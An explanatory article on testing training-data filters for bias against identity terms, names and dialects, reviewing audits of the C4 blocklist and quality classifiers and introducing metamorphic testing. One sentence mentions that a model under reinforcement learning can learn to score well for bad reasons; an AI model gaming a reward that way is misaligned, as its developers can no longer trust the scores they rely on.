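# Testing training-data filters for group bias by swapping identity terms, names, dialects and languages

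## What is a data filter, and when does it treat groups differently?

Language models learn mostly from text copied from the public web, and developers discard most of what they copy before training begins. A data filter is any rule or model that decides whether a document enters the training set. It can be a word list, a numerical limit on length or punctuation, a trained classifier, or a language model that scores documents against written criteria. If a filter rejects documents about gay people, or documents in a minority dialect, more often than comparable documents, the trained model has less of that text to learn from.

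One way to look for such a difference is to change one thing about a document and check whether the filter's decision changes. A tester might replace "gay" with "straight", swap one first name for another, or rewrite the document in a different dialect or language. The two versions form a counterfactual pair, and if the filter accepts one and rejects the other, the pair is a flip. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers use the term "metamorphic relation" for a rule stating how a change in input should affect the output. What a flip means depends on how the filter works.

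### One web page, several filters

Most large training sets start from Common Crawl, a public archive of around 250 billion scraped web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits every filter into a utility function and a selection mechanism. The utility function gives each document a number, and the selection mechanism uses that number to decide whether to keep the document, usually by applying a threshold.

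Suppose the page is a 400-word blog post in which a woman describes moving house with her wife and uses the word "lesbian" once. In a pipeline like the one in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, the first step checks only the web address. The Olmo developers dropped pages whose addresses contain banned words or fragments of words, which removed about 1% of their 252.6 billion documents.

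A blocklist applies the same idea to the text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a widely used English corpus whose makers discarded every document containing even one word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". If the list held "lesbian", the blog post would be discarded whatever its other 399 words were. A one-word rule is also more likely to remove long documents. C4 has 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) without the blocklist step, and 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens with it. The list therefore removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, and the average discarded document was more than three times as long as the average document kept.

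The list is still in use, sometimes in a milder form. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first model, computed the share of a document's words that appear on the German and English versions of the list, and set the limit at 0.005, or one word in 200. With "lesbian" on the list, the blog post would score 0.0025 and pass, but an 80-word paragraph from it, reposted as a comment, would score 0.0125 and fail. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) dropped the list and cleaned documents line by line. It kept 16.4% more tokens than a configuration with the list and got better benchmark scores, though it also changed other rules.

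Numerical rules account for most of the early removals. The rules for DeepMind's Gopher model reject documents that have fewer than 50 or more than 100,000 words, have more than one "#" for every ten words, or consist of over 30% repeated lines. The blog post passes unless it has too many hashtags. In the Olmo 3 pipeline, length limits removed 40% of the starting pool, symbol rules 22% and repetition rules 13%.

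The language identifier comes next. It uses short runs of letters to estimate the probability that a document is in a given language. For English, C4 used a minimum probability of 0.99, while two later web corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma, used 0.65 and 0.5. These thresholds are not quite comparable because C4 used a different identifier from the other two. Albalak and colleagues note that a lower threshold lets in more text in other languages but can offset the identifiers' bias against dialects that minority groups speak, such as African American English, the rule-governed variety of English used by many African Americans.

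The order of the steps affects how large each filter's effect looks. The English filter in *Olmo 3* removed 2.4% of the starting pool, but only about 51 billion documents remained by the time it ran, so it rejected roughly 12% of what reached it. Reordering the steps would change the share of removals credited to each filter but not the final corpus. To measure what one filter does, a tester therefore has to run it alone on a fixed set of documents.

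A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how offensive or harmful a text is. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which built Portuguese models, set aside the 2.9 million documents with a toxicity score above 3 and kept 372 million. Whether such a filter keeps our blog post depends on how often "lesbian" appeared in the classifier's toxic examples.

A quality classifier scores how good a document is as training text, which in practice means how similar it is to some reference collection. For Olmo 3, the positive examples came from question-and-answer data and conversations with chatbots, and the negative examples came from ordinary web text. A diary entry about moving boxes doesn't closely resemble either kind of positive example. The cut-off for keeping a document may be a fixed score, such as the 0.018112 that Gowtham and colleagues give for DCLM, a much-copied pipeline.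 It may also be a rank. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, used web pages from the top 10% by classifier score. With a rank threshold, whether a page is kept depends on the other pages in the pool as well as on its own text.

The Olmo 3 developers sorted pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 bands by quality score, and repeated the better bands rather than just accepting or rejecting each page. In their example curve, the bottom 40% is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. A test that only counts changes between accepted and rejected could therefore miss some effects of a word swap. The swap could move a page from the top band to the next one down, where it would still be accepted but would appear less often in the training data. One of the 24 topics is "Adult Content", so a swap might also move the page into a different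 topic with a different weight.

### Scoring against written rules

The newest kind of filter is a language model that reads a document and grades it against criteria in plain English. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Rule-based Data Selection for Large Language Models*, also automated the writing of the criteria. They asked GPT-4 for 50 rules suited to a task. A smaller model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, then scored 10,000 sample documents against each rule on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the rules measured nearly the same thing, so they picked ten using a determinantal point process, a random procedure that favours sets of dissimilar rules. The smaller model then scored every document on those ten rules, and the document's score $v$ was the average.

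Li and colleagues drew documents at random, with probability proportional to $e^{v}$, instead of applying a cut-off. Since $v$ lies between 0 and 1, a document with the highest score is only about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one with the lowest. If a document loses half a point on one of the ten rules, its average score drops by 0.05 and it becomes about 5% less likely to be drawn. Under a hard threshold, the same loss could exclude a borderline document entirely.

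The method improved results slightly for general training and more for specialised tasks. A small model trained on 20,000 documents that the method chose from a million averaged 43.2 on five general benchmarks, compared with 42.5 for random selection. On code, a larger model scored 48.6, compared with 38.7.

The rules in Li and colleagues' appendix make it hard to accept their description of the process as "free from human biases". For medical text, the ten selected rules include one requiring no grammatical or spelling errors. The procedure did not select another that asked for texts in multiple languages. For film reviews, the 50 candidates included a rule limiting grammar errors and a rule asking for various English dialects, and the printed selection contains the first but not the second. (The same ten index numbers appear for code, so one of those two rows may be a copying error.) "She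 been told him" is correct African American English for "she told him long ago". A grader that judges by Standard American English, the variety treated as the norm in US schools and media, would mark it as an error, even if no human intended that.

Later projects have kept the written criteria but changed how the scores are used. In *propella-1* (2026), a model labels each document on 18 properties with fixed categories, and developers combine the labels into their own filters. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) kept only documents that scored above the median on each of factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. This is much stricter than averaging the scores, because a strong score on accuracy cannot make up for a weak one on structure. *Introspective X Training* (2026), which used scores from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, acknowledges that its rubric "likely conflates conventionality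 with quality". The remark is about computer code, where boilerplate scored well. If the same is true of prose, writers of less conventional English would get lower scores.

Grading billions of documents with a large model is expensive, so developers often grade a sample and train a small classifier to copy the grades. For the Hindi model in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), a large model rated 320,000 documents for educational usefulness and toxicity, and a small classifier trained on those ratings did the final filtering. The written criteria then affect decisions only through the small classifier, so a test has to target that classifier. Such classifiers can react to style alone. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered in this way. Rephrasing documents in the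 style of Wikipedia reversed the classifier's decision on about 7% of them.

### Why a filter works like a reward

In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that training pushes a model to raise. A filter plays nearly the same part in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each document $x$, the training program computes an adjustment $g(x)$ that would make $x$ more probable under the model. Xu and colleagues express the total adjustment as a weighted sum:

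$$\sum_x q(x)\, g(x)$$

A filter is the case in which all accepted documents share one weight $q(x)$ and rejected documents have weight zero. If the model had written the documents and $q(x)$ were a reward, training with these weights would be the basic update rule of reinforcement learning. But a model under reinforcement learning can learn to produce outputs that score well for bad reasons, whereas a filter scores pages that already exist, so the model only inherits the filter's mistakes.

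The model inherits the filter's choices without any visible error. A rejected document never updates the model or counts toward the training loss, so the developer sees no sign in the training metrics when a rule discards the wrong pages. If the held-out test documents went through the same filter, they lack the same kinds of text and won't reveal the gap either. Benchmarks can also miss it. Gowtham and colleagues chose the thresholds for their two quality classifiers by comparing scores on nine standard benchmarks, and they had trained one of the classifiers to favour pages resembling those benchmarks' own training questions. A threshold chosen this way could halve the amount of text in some dialect without lowering the score.

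Side effects do turn up when somebody looks for them. Albalak and colleagues describe an experiment with toxicity filters in which the resulting models produced less toxic text but also became worse at recognising it. And strictness may buy less than developers assume: *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which compared standard filters with looser ones, calls pretraining "surprisingly resilient". (The usual RefinedWeb-style rules left only 13% of the data.)

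Written rules are also used in both roles, and a badly worded rule does similar damage in either. Li and colleagues consider their method related to an OpenAI system that feeds grades on 21 safety rules straight into reinforcement learning. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes a program that picks the most important rules for each example and uses them to label training data for a reward model.

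### Text about a group and text by its members

Dodge and colleagues found that the C4 blocklist disproportionately removes text "from and about minority individuals". Text from a group and text about it are different sets of documents, and the blog post belongs to both. A post by the same author about tax returns would be by a lesbian but about something else. A heterosexual doctor's article on lesbians' health is about the group but not written by a member, and the same is true of a hate forum thread about lesbians.

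Text about a group is fairly easy to find because it contains words that refer to the group. Text by its members is harder to find because web pages seldom carry reliable information about who wrote them, so researchers use proxies. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American English in 12 training corpora, counts a text when a dialect classifier ranks that variety as the most likely. This approach misses African American authors who write in Standard American English, and it can include people who imitate African American English.

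The choice of edit depends on whether the test is meant to show how a filter handles text about a group or text by its members. Swapping identity terms tests the first, and rewriting a document in another dialect comes closer to testing the second. Swapping names can test either, because a name can belong to the subject of a page or to its author.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"The filter treats groups differently" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own measurement. Let $f(x)=1$ when the filter accepts document $x$ and $f(x)=0$ when it rejects $x$.

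The pass-rate gap compares two groups' documents as they naturally occur:

$$P(f=1 \mid A) - P(f=1 \mid B)$$

The effect of the group feature alone is the average of $f(x_A) - f(x_B)$ over counterfactual pairs, each made up of a document and its altered copy. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the filter's decision changes, regardless of direction.

The gap in wrongful rejections looks only at documents that deserve to pass:

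$$P(f=0 \mid \text{deserving}, A) - P(f=0 \mid \text{deserving}, B)$$

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose a blocklist contains "lesbian", which is both a category on pornography sites and a word many women use for themselves. The list's other entries catch every pornographic page and no ordinary ones, and the developers want to exclude only pornography. A tester collects 1,000 pages about lesbians, of which 400 are pornographic and 600 are ordinary. Half of the ordinary pages use the word "lesbian", and the rest say "gay women" or mention somebody's wife. A second collection has 1,000 pages about straight women, none of which contain the word "lesbian", and 100 of them are pornographic.

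The filter accepts 300 pages from the first collection and 900 from the second, a pass-rate gap of 60 points. To isolate the word's effect, the tester takes 200 seed documents from the second collection in which "straight" describes a woman and replaces that word with "lesbian". If 20 of the seeds are pornographic, the filter rejects both versions of those. In the other 180 pairs, it accepts the original and rejects the swapped version, so the flip rate is 90%. To measure wrongful rejections, the tester needs people to read the pages and mark the ordinary ones. The filter rejects 300 of the 600 ordinary pages in the first collection and none of the 900 in the second, a gap of 50 points. The developers then delete "lesbian" from the list, and the tester measures again.

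| Quantity | "Lesbian" on the list | "Lesbian" deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass-rate gap | 60 points | 30 points |
| Flip rate, "straight" to "lesbian" | 90% | 0% |
| Gap in wrongful rejections | 50 points | 0 points |

Half of the pass-rate gap remains after the repair because the first collection contains more pornography. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on what the developers want to exclude, which swapping words can't determine. A tester could also easily miss the fault. Swapping "straight" for "gay" would not have changed any of the filter's decisions even before the repair, because "gay" was never on the list.

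A rule that rejects pages of fewer than 50 words has a flip rate of zero when one word replaces another, because the word count stays the same. But it can still produce a large gap in wrongful rejections if one group's worthwhile writing is mostly in short forum posts.

That gap is closest to what people usually mean by unfairness, but it takes the most work to measure because somebody has to decide which documents deserve to pass. Using a language model as the judge saves work but is risky. Li and colleagues checked their ratings against a "ground truth" taken from GPT-4's comparisons of 50 documents. If the judge and the filter are both biased against a dialect, the judge will mark the rejected pages as undeserving, and the measured gap will be close to zero.

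## Whose text do existing filters remove?

Most of what researchers know about how filters affect social groups comes from audits of unaltered text, which measure a pass-rate gap or something close to it. Because no text has to be rewritten, an audit can cover millions of documents, and it measures losses that occur in real training sets. Audits are much less useful for explaining why those losses happen.

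### The C4 blocklist

In 2021 Dodge and colleagues compared two versions of C4 that differed only in the blocklist step. They sorted documents by variety of English using a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets with known locations. The model had learned which words are common where the US census records many Black, Hispanic or white residents. It gives each document a probability for each of four categories, African American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English and "other", and they assigned the document to the most probable one.

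The blocklist removed 42% of the documents in the African American English category and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned ones, but only 6.2% of the White-aligned ones. *Data Caricatures* later used the same classifier and counted 447,032 African American English documents before the blocklist step and 280,604 after it, a similar drop of 37%.

The category made up about 0.11% of C4 before the blocklist step and 0.07% after it, so dropping the list would restore many documents but still leave the category tiny. The rest of the shortage must come from the web itself, what Common Crawl copies, the other cleaning rules, or the classifier's failure to recognise the variety.

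Dodge and colleagues also grouped 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary to see what they were about. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Words for sexual orientation were more strongly associated with removal than words for race or ethnicity. In a hand-read sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were inoffensive or not sexual, and several of those discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

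So most pages in that sample were the kind the list was meant to catch. The percentages also can't give the rate of wrongful rejection, because the sample included no pages the filter had accepted.

### Quality scores and subject matter

A year later, *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined quality classifiers. OpenAI had described GPT-3's filter but not released it, so the researchers rebuilt it. The classifier uses words and short phrases to estimate whether a page is more like books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit than like a random web page. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Each school's postcode can be matched to census data on the people who live there, which avoids guessing writers' backgrounds from their prose.

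Newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores, with correlations of around 0.3. A regression on 968 schools then estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. A newspaper in an entirely urban county would score about 7 percentage points higher than one in an entirely rural county. Doubling local home values added one point. Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than private ones, so wealth alone doesn't explain the scores. Together, the factors explained 14% of the variation between schools.

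Topic had much larger effects. In a separate regression on 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. The regression on schools did not control for topic, so some of the 7-point gap could be due to topic if rural newspapers run more restaurant reviews and fewer pieces about elections.

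Gururangan and colleagues found little agreement between the classifier's scores and other measures of quality, which weakens the explanation that the low-scoring articles were simply worse. The classifier gave similar scores to articles from factually reliable and unreliable news outlets. On essays from an English proficiency exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the mark did.

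In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to ten filters and 10.3 million websites. They found sites with an "about" page, extracted the owner's interests, occupation and country from it, and ran the filters on a random page from the same site. They left out race and gender because people state them less often on "about" pages and a guess could easily be wrong.

Developers use different thresholds, so for the classifiers Lucy and colleagues mostly simulated a common one, dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. At that threshold, their copy of the GPT-3 filter dropped 33% of home inspectors' pages. When they kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, it kept 37% of game developers' pages. Pages from less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

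The Gopher rules, which only count things such as words, symbols and repeated lines, also produced large gaps. They removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from a cluster whose most typical words were "fashion" and "women". The researchers read pages from heavily filtered clusters like this one and found that the pages with low English scores were lists of product names and specifications that had probably sat beside photographs. An auditor who searched for the word "women" could have counted those shop listings as text about women and reported that the filter was biased against such text.

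The Gopher rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages. Nearly all the other filters also removed a larger share of organisations' pages, even among pages on the same topic. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a company can pay a professional writer.

### English from outside the main English-speaking countries

Four of the ten filters were language identifiers. One of them, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Topic partly explains this gap too, because 29.2% of the Eastern Asian sites fell into a single cluster, typified by the words "quality" and "equipment", that the filters scored low. But when Lucy and colleagues held topic and page length fixed in regressions, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four language identifiers.

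This is the best evidence in any of these audits that something besides topic affects the scores. But the topic variable came from the "about" page, while the filter scored a different page, so the regression controlled for the site's topic but not the page's. Some of the low scores were also correct. Pages from Eastern Asia often included paragraphs in Chinese, which an English filter should score lower. Other pages were in English but full of local names for people, places and products, which the identifiers misclassified as another language. Only the second group was scored wrongly, and the regression doesn't separate the two. The study could also have missed some errors, because every page had already passed a mild English filter, which removed the worst-scoring English.

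Developers rarely run such checks on their own filters. The Dolma corpus's developers did, testing their toxicity classifier on English from nine countries. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), which reviews 55 technical reports on language models, singles out this test as a notable exception.

### Pictures with captions

*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audits a filter applied to DataComp, a collection of web images with their captions. The filter uses CLIP, a model that turns images and text into lists of numbers that a program can compare, and keeps the 30% of pairs in which caption and image match best. Because the filter scores the match and ignores how good the writing is, the audit's results don't carry over directly to text filters.

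Hong and colleagues ran the filter on 12.8 million pairs and searched the captions with the same identity terms that Dodge and colleagues had used on C4. Captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" again passed less often than captions with other identity terms. The researchers excluded "black" and "white" because most captions containing them described clothes.

They also used Amazon's face-analysis software to guess the gender and age of the person in 11,000 images that showed a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42% before filtering and 64% afterwards. Among children and teenagers, though, the filter kept a larger share of the images labelled female than of those labelled male. In a separate sorting by race, images labelled Black passed most often, followed by those labelled white and then those labelled Asian, so the filter did not consistently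 remove more images of minorities.

Hong and colleagues warn that the gaps may not be causal. Images of one group may come from websites that caption images better, and nobody could check that across the whole collection.

### African American English and sixteen filters

*Data Caricatures* tested newer filters for dialect bias. The study took two equally sized sets of documents from RedPajama-v2, a large pool of lightly filtered web text. The tweet-trained classifier gave each document in the first set at least an 80% probability of being African American English, and rated those in the second White-aligned with the same confidence. The researchers then ran both sets through 16 filters, including a language identifier, a toxicity classifier, several quality classifiers and language models that grade text.

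Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American English documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is surprising because Wikipedia is so formal.

The filters report their results on different scales, so the researchers converted each score $x$ to

$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

and compared the averages. An average is not a pass rate. If nearly all the documents in both sets score well above a filter's threshold, a lower average costs one group almost nothing. If the threshold falls between the two averages, the same difference could cost it most of its documents. "Thirteen of 16" therefore counts the filters that lean one way, without measuring how much text they would remove.

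The White-aligned documents were also about one and a half times as long, on average, as those in the other set, and Lucy and colleagues had found that eight of their nine model-based filters gave longer pages higher scores.

### Mentions of women and men

Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot, found the names of people in them, and looked up each person's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. Each sample had about 128,000 mentions. They sorted the mentions into four groups and measured what share of each group seven filters removed.

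| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
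| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Most of the word lists and toxicity classifiers removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. Both quality classifiers removed a larger share of mentions of men, and they removed far more text. Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. Based on the figures above, the C4 blocklist alone would lower that to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText classifier alone would raise it to 24.7%.

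Stranisci and Hardmeier nevertheless conclude that filtering affects women most. They set the quality results aside because those classifiers are poor at removing harmful text. The OpenWebText classifier kept 69.3% of the sentences that other filters had marked as harmful. That is a good reason not to rely on it for safety, but quality filters remove mentions from the training set just as toxicity filters do, so the net effect on women depends on which filters a developer combines.

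In the removed sentences that mentioned Western women, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among their five most common occupations before filtering. For Western men, the most common occupations in the removed sentences were nearly the same as those before filtering. The phrase "married to" was among the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list, so an ordinary biographical sentence could trigger it. The most frequent matches for the C4 blocklist included "dick", which is also a man's name.

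### The 2026 audit of identity mentions

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, moved from named people to sentences that mention a gender or a place of origin. They tested four filters: the C4 blocklist, the Hatebase list, the Dolma toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs rather than its training data.

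The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4% of the sentences about women, 47.3% of those about men, and 99.3% of those about Central Americans.

Stranisci and colleagues describe the identity analysis as covering 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so these numbers are not shares of ordinary web text. Suppose the web sample held 100,000 sentences about Central Americans and the filters together flagged 300. If the blocklist flagged 298 of those, its rate would be 99.3%, even though it had passed 99.7% of the sentences about Central Americans. For comparison, in the earlier audit by Stranisci and Hardmeier, which used the same Common Crawl snapshot, the same list removed between 1.6% and 4.2% of mentions.

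The published rates don't quite fit that description either:

| Sentences mentioning | C4 blocklist | Dolma classifier | Hatebase | HateBERT | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 6.0% | 0.1% | 76.9% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 93.1% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 77.3% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 100.9% |
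| Central Americans | 99.3% | 8.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 108.0% |

If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the rates in each row would add up to 100% or more. The row for men adds up to 76.9%, so either at least 23% of those sentences passed all four filters or the rates contain an error. The comparison between women and men is hard to interpret without knowing which.

Two of the three guardrails flagged over 95% of the Central American sentences. The guardrails classify whole sentences instead of looking up single words, so the most likely explanation is that many of these sentences came from pornographic or escort sites. In that case, the word "Mexican" or "Guatemalan" may not have affected the decision.

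Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged. One example, flagged by the Dolma classifier, is a sentence about scraping rough skin to examine a wart. The students agreed with each other on 85% of their judgments. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, so 88.5% is not an estimate for flagged text in general. But at least by these two students' standards, the filters make many mistakes on difficult cases.

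### Genre, topic and wrong labels

All these audits share a problem. Groups differ in what they write about, where they publish and how long their documents are, and filters react to all of those things. An invented example shows how much genre alone can do. Suppose a filter ignores dialect completely. It rejects 60% of entertainment pages and 5% of everything else. If 60% of the documents in one dialect are entertainment pages, the filter rejects

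$$0.60 \times 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.05 = 38\%$$

of them. If only 2% of the documents in another dialect are entertainment pages, it rejects 6.1%. Those rates are close to the ones for African American and White-aligned English in C4.

There is some evidence that genre matters in the real case. *Data Caricatures* could match only 5% of the African American English documents in C4 to a directory of websites, but most of those came from entertainment sites. The paper also tested 16 filters on three collections of African American English: transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven filters gave the conversations the highest scores, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. All three collections were in roughly the same variety of English, so genre, vocabulary or length must have caused the differences.

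However, lyrics alone can't explain the C4 gap. Close to 15% of the African American English documents shared a run of eight tokens with a known hip hop song before the blocklist step, and 12% did afterwards. Those shares and the document counts suggest that the blocklist removed roughly 35% of the documents with no detectable lyrics. The search missed songs with altered spellings, so the true figure may differ somewhat, but it is unlikely to be as low as 6%.

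Genre and dialect are sometimes difficult to separate, even in principle. The C4 blocklist includes a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed and use among themselves. The filter removes any page that contains it, even though the word is part of how some Black people write.

Regression can control only for differences that someone has measured. A topic variable with 50 values puts a wedding photographer's price list and an essay on photography in the same category. Adding variables narrows the range of explanations, but an unmeasured difference could still explain the result.

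The group labels can also be wrong. For *Data Caricatures*, three native speakers of African American English read C4 documents that the classifier had assigned to that variety. They found features of it in 44.7% of the documents that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names, and at least one was in Hawaiian Creole. Even among the texts with these features, the readers thought about half were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and some came from companies' social media accounts.

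The test of 16 filters used documents whose dialect labels had a probability of at least 0.8. The readers checked documents from C4, while the filters ran on RedPajama-v2, so the label error rate may differ. Most of the documents they read had also passed the blocklist, which may have removed much of the genuine dialect. But if the labels were anywhere near as unreliable in RedPajama-v2, the test compared White-aligned text mostly with keyword lists, which a quality filter should reject.

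Wrong labels also change what the 42% figure for C4 can support. Let $p$ be the share of documents in the African American English category that really are in that variety, $a$ the removal rate for those documents, and $b$ the removal rate for the mislabelled ones. Then

$$0.42 = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.4, which is roughly what the readers found. The blocklist could then have removed none of the genuine documents and 70% of the mislabelled ones, or all of the genuine documents and about 3% of the mislabelled ones. The 42% figure is consistent with both extremes and anything in between.

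Other evidence makes the lower extreme unlikely. A separate program that detects grammatical features found all 17 features of African American English less often after the blocklist step than before it. One of the most common, leaving out "is" in sentences such as "he running", became much rarer. The blocklist therefore probably does remove genuine African American English at a high rate, but the published figures are not enough to calculate that rate.

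Better labels would make the measured gap more accurate, and finer topic categories would make the comparison fairer, but the audits would still be comparing two different sets of documents. To find out whether a filter reacts to the group itself, a tester has to determine whether the same document would have passed if only the group feature had been different. None of these audits could determine that.

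## How can a filter be tested when the right decision is unknown?

Programmers usually test a program on inputs for which they already know the right output, but with a data filter they seldom know it. Whether the blog post about moving house belongs in a training set depends on what the developers want the model to learn. They can't find out by experiment, because one post among billions makes no measurable difference to the finished model. People can judge the post, but they are slow and sometimes disagree, as the two linguistics students did in the 2026 audit.

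Software engineers call this the oracle problem. A test oracle is any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe the lack of automatic oracles as a bottleneck. A computer can generate test inputs in bulk, but without an automatic oracle a person has to check the outputs. Where no full oracle exists, a tester may be able to build a partial one, which catches some mistakes without needing the right answers.

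### Comparing a program's outputs with each other

Suppose a program gives the sine of 12 as −0.5365. Hardly anyone could say whether that is right without using another program to check. But the sine function has a useful property:

$$\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$$

A tester can therefore run the program again on $\pi - 12$, which is about −8.858, and see whether the answer is the same. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) introduces the method with this example. If the programmer had confused radians with degrees, the program would print 0.208 for 12 and −0.154 for −8.858. The tester would know that the program was faulty without knowing the sine of either number.

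A program that doubled every sine would pass this test, because both answers would be wrong by the same factor. Every correct program satisfies a valid metamorphic relation, but some incorrect programs do too.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the technique in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). They objected to setting aside tests that a program passes, because a tester can build new tests from them. One of their examples is a program that searches for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. A small coding mistake makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place. But when the tester searches for the numbers on either side of 25, which are 18 and 40, the program finds neither.

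Another of their examples, a program that finds the shortest route between two points, is more like a filter. On a large map, it is impractical to check that a route is the shortest. But a tester can swap the start and the destination, and if every road runs both ways, the distance should stay the same.

Relations can also be inequalities. Adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results. When Segura and colleagues searched Google for "metamorphic", they got about 4.2 million results, and adding "testing" reduced that to 8,380. An increase would have exposed a fault, even though nobody knows the correct number for either search.

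### Writing relations for a filter

Let $t$ be an edit, such as replacing "straight" with "lesbian", and let $f(x)$ again be 1 for an accepted document and 0 for a rejected one. An invariance relation is a rule that the edit should not change the decision:

$$f(t(x)) = f(x)$$

If two versions of a page deserve the same decision but the filter's decision flips between them, one of its decisions must be wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which. If the swap changes what the page means, both decisions may be right, so testers have to exclude these asymmetric pairs.

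Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it approves all correct behaviour, and sound if it approves only correct behaviour. If asymmetric pairs are excluded, an invariance relation is complete but not sound. A filter that makes the right decision on every page satisfies it, but so does a filter that wrongly rejects both versions of every pair.

Relations also differ in how easily a program can satisfy them by luck, a property that Segura and colleagues call tightness. Two unrelated numbers will almost never agree to four decimal places, so the sine relation is tight. An accept-or-reject decision has only two possible values, so invariance is much looser. A filter that ignored the text and accepted 95% of documents at random would flip only

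$$2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$$

of pairs. One pair that passes is therefore very weak evidence, and even a low flip rate can come from a filter whose decisions are arbitrary.

Scores contain more information than decisions. If the filter gives each document a score $s(x)$, the tester can allow a small difference $\varepsilon$:

$$|s(t(x)) - s(x)| \le \varepsilon$$

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, use this form for a classifier of toxic comments rather than a data filter. Their baseline model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%, a difference larger than any sensible tolerance.

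Smaller differences are harder to judge because the right tolerance depends on how the developers use the score. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, counted an invariance failure only if a model's prediction changed and its probability also moved by more than 0.1. That tolerance would be far too large for DCLM's quality classifier, whose threshold is about 0.018. A word swap could lower a page's score from 0.05 to 0.01, a change of only 0.04, and exclude it from the training set. Under Li and colleagues' random draw, a tolerance of 0.1 would let one version be about a tenth more likely to enter the training set than the other.

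A test of scores can also detect a strong reaction that a test of decisions misses. If a swap lowers a page's score from 0.9 to 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, the filter accepts both versions. But its reaction to the word could affect decisions if the developers later raised the threshold.

### Why invariance tests are not enough

A filter that accepts everything or rejects everything satisfies every invariance relation, so testers also need to check that a filter's decisions change when they should.

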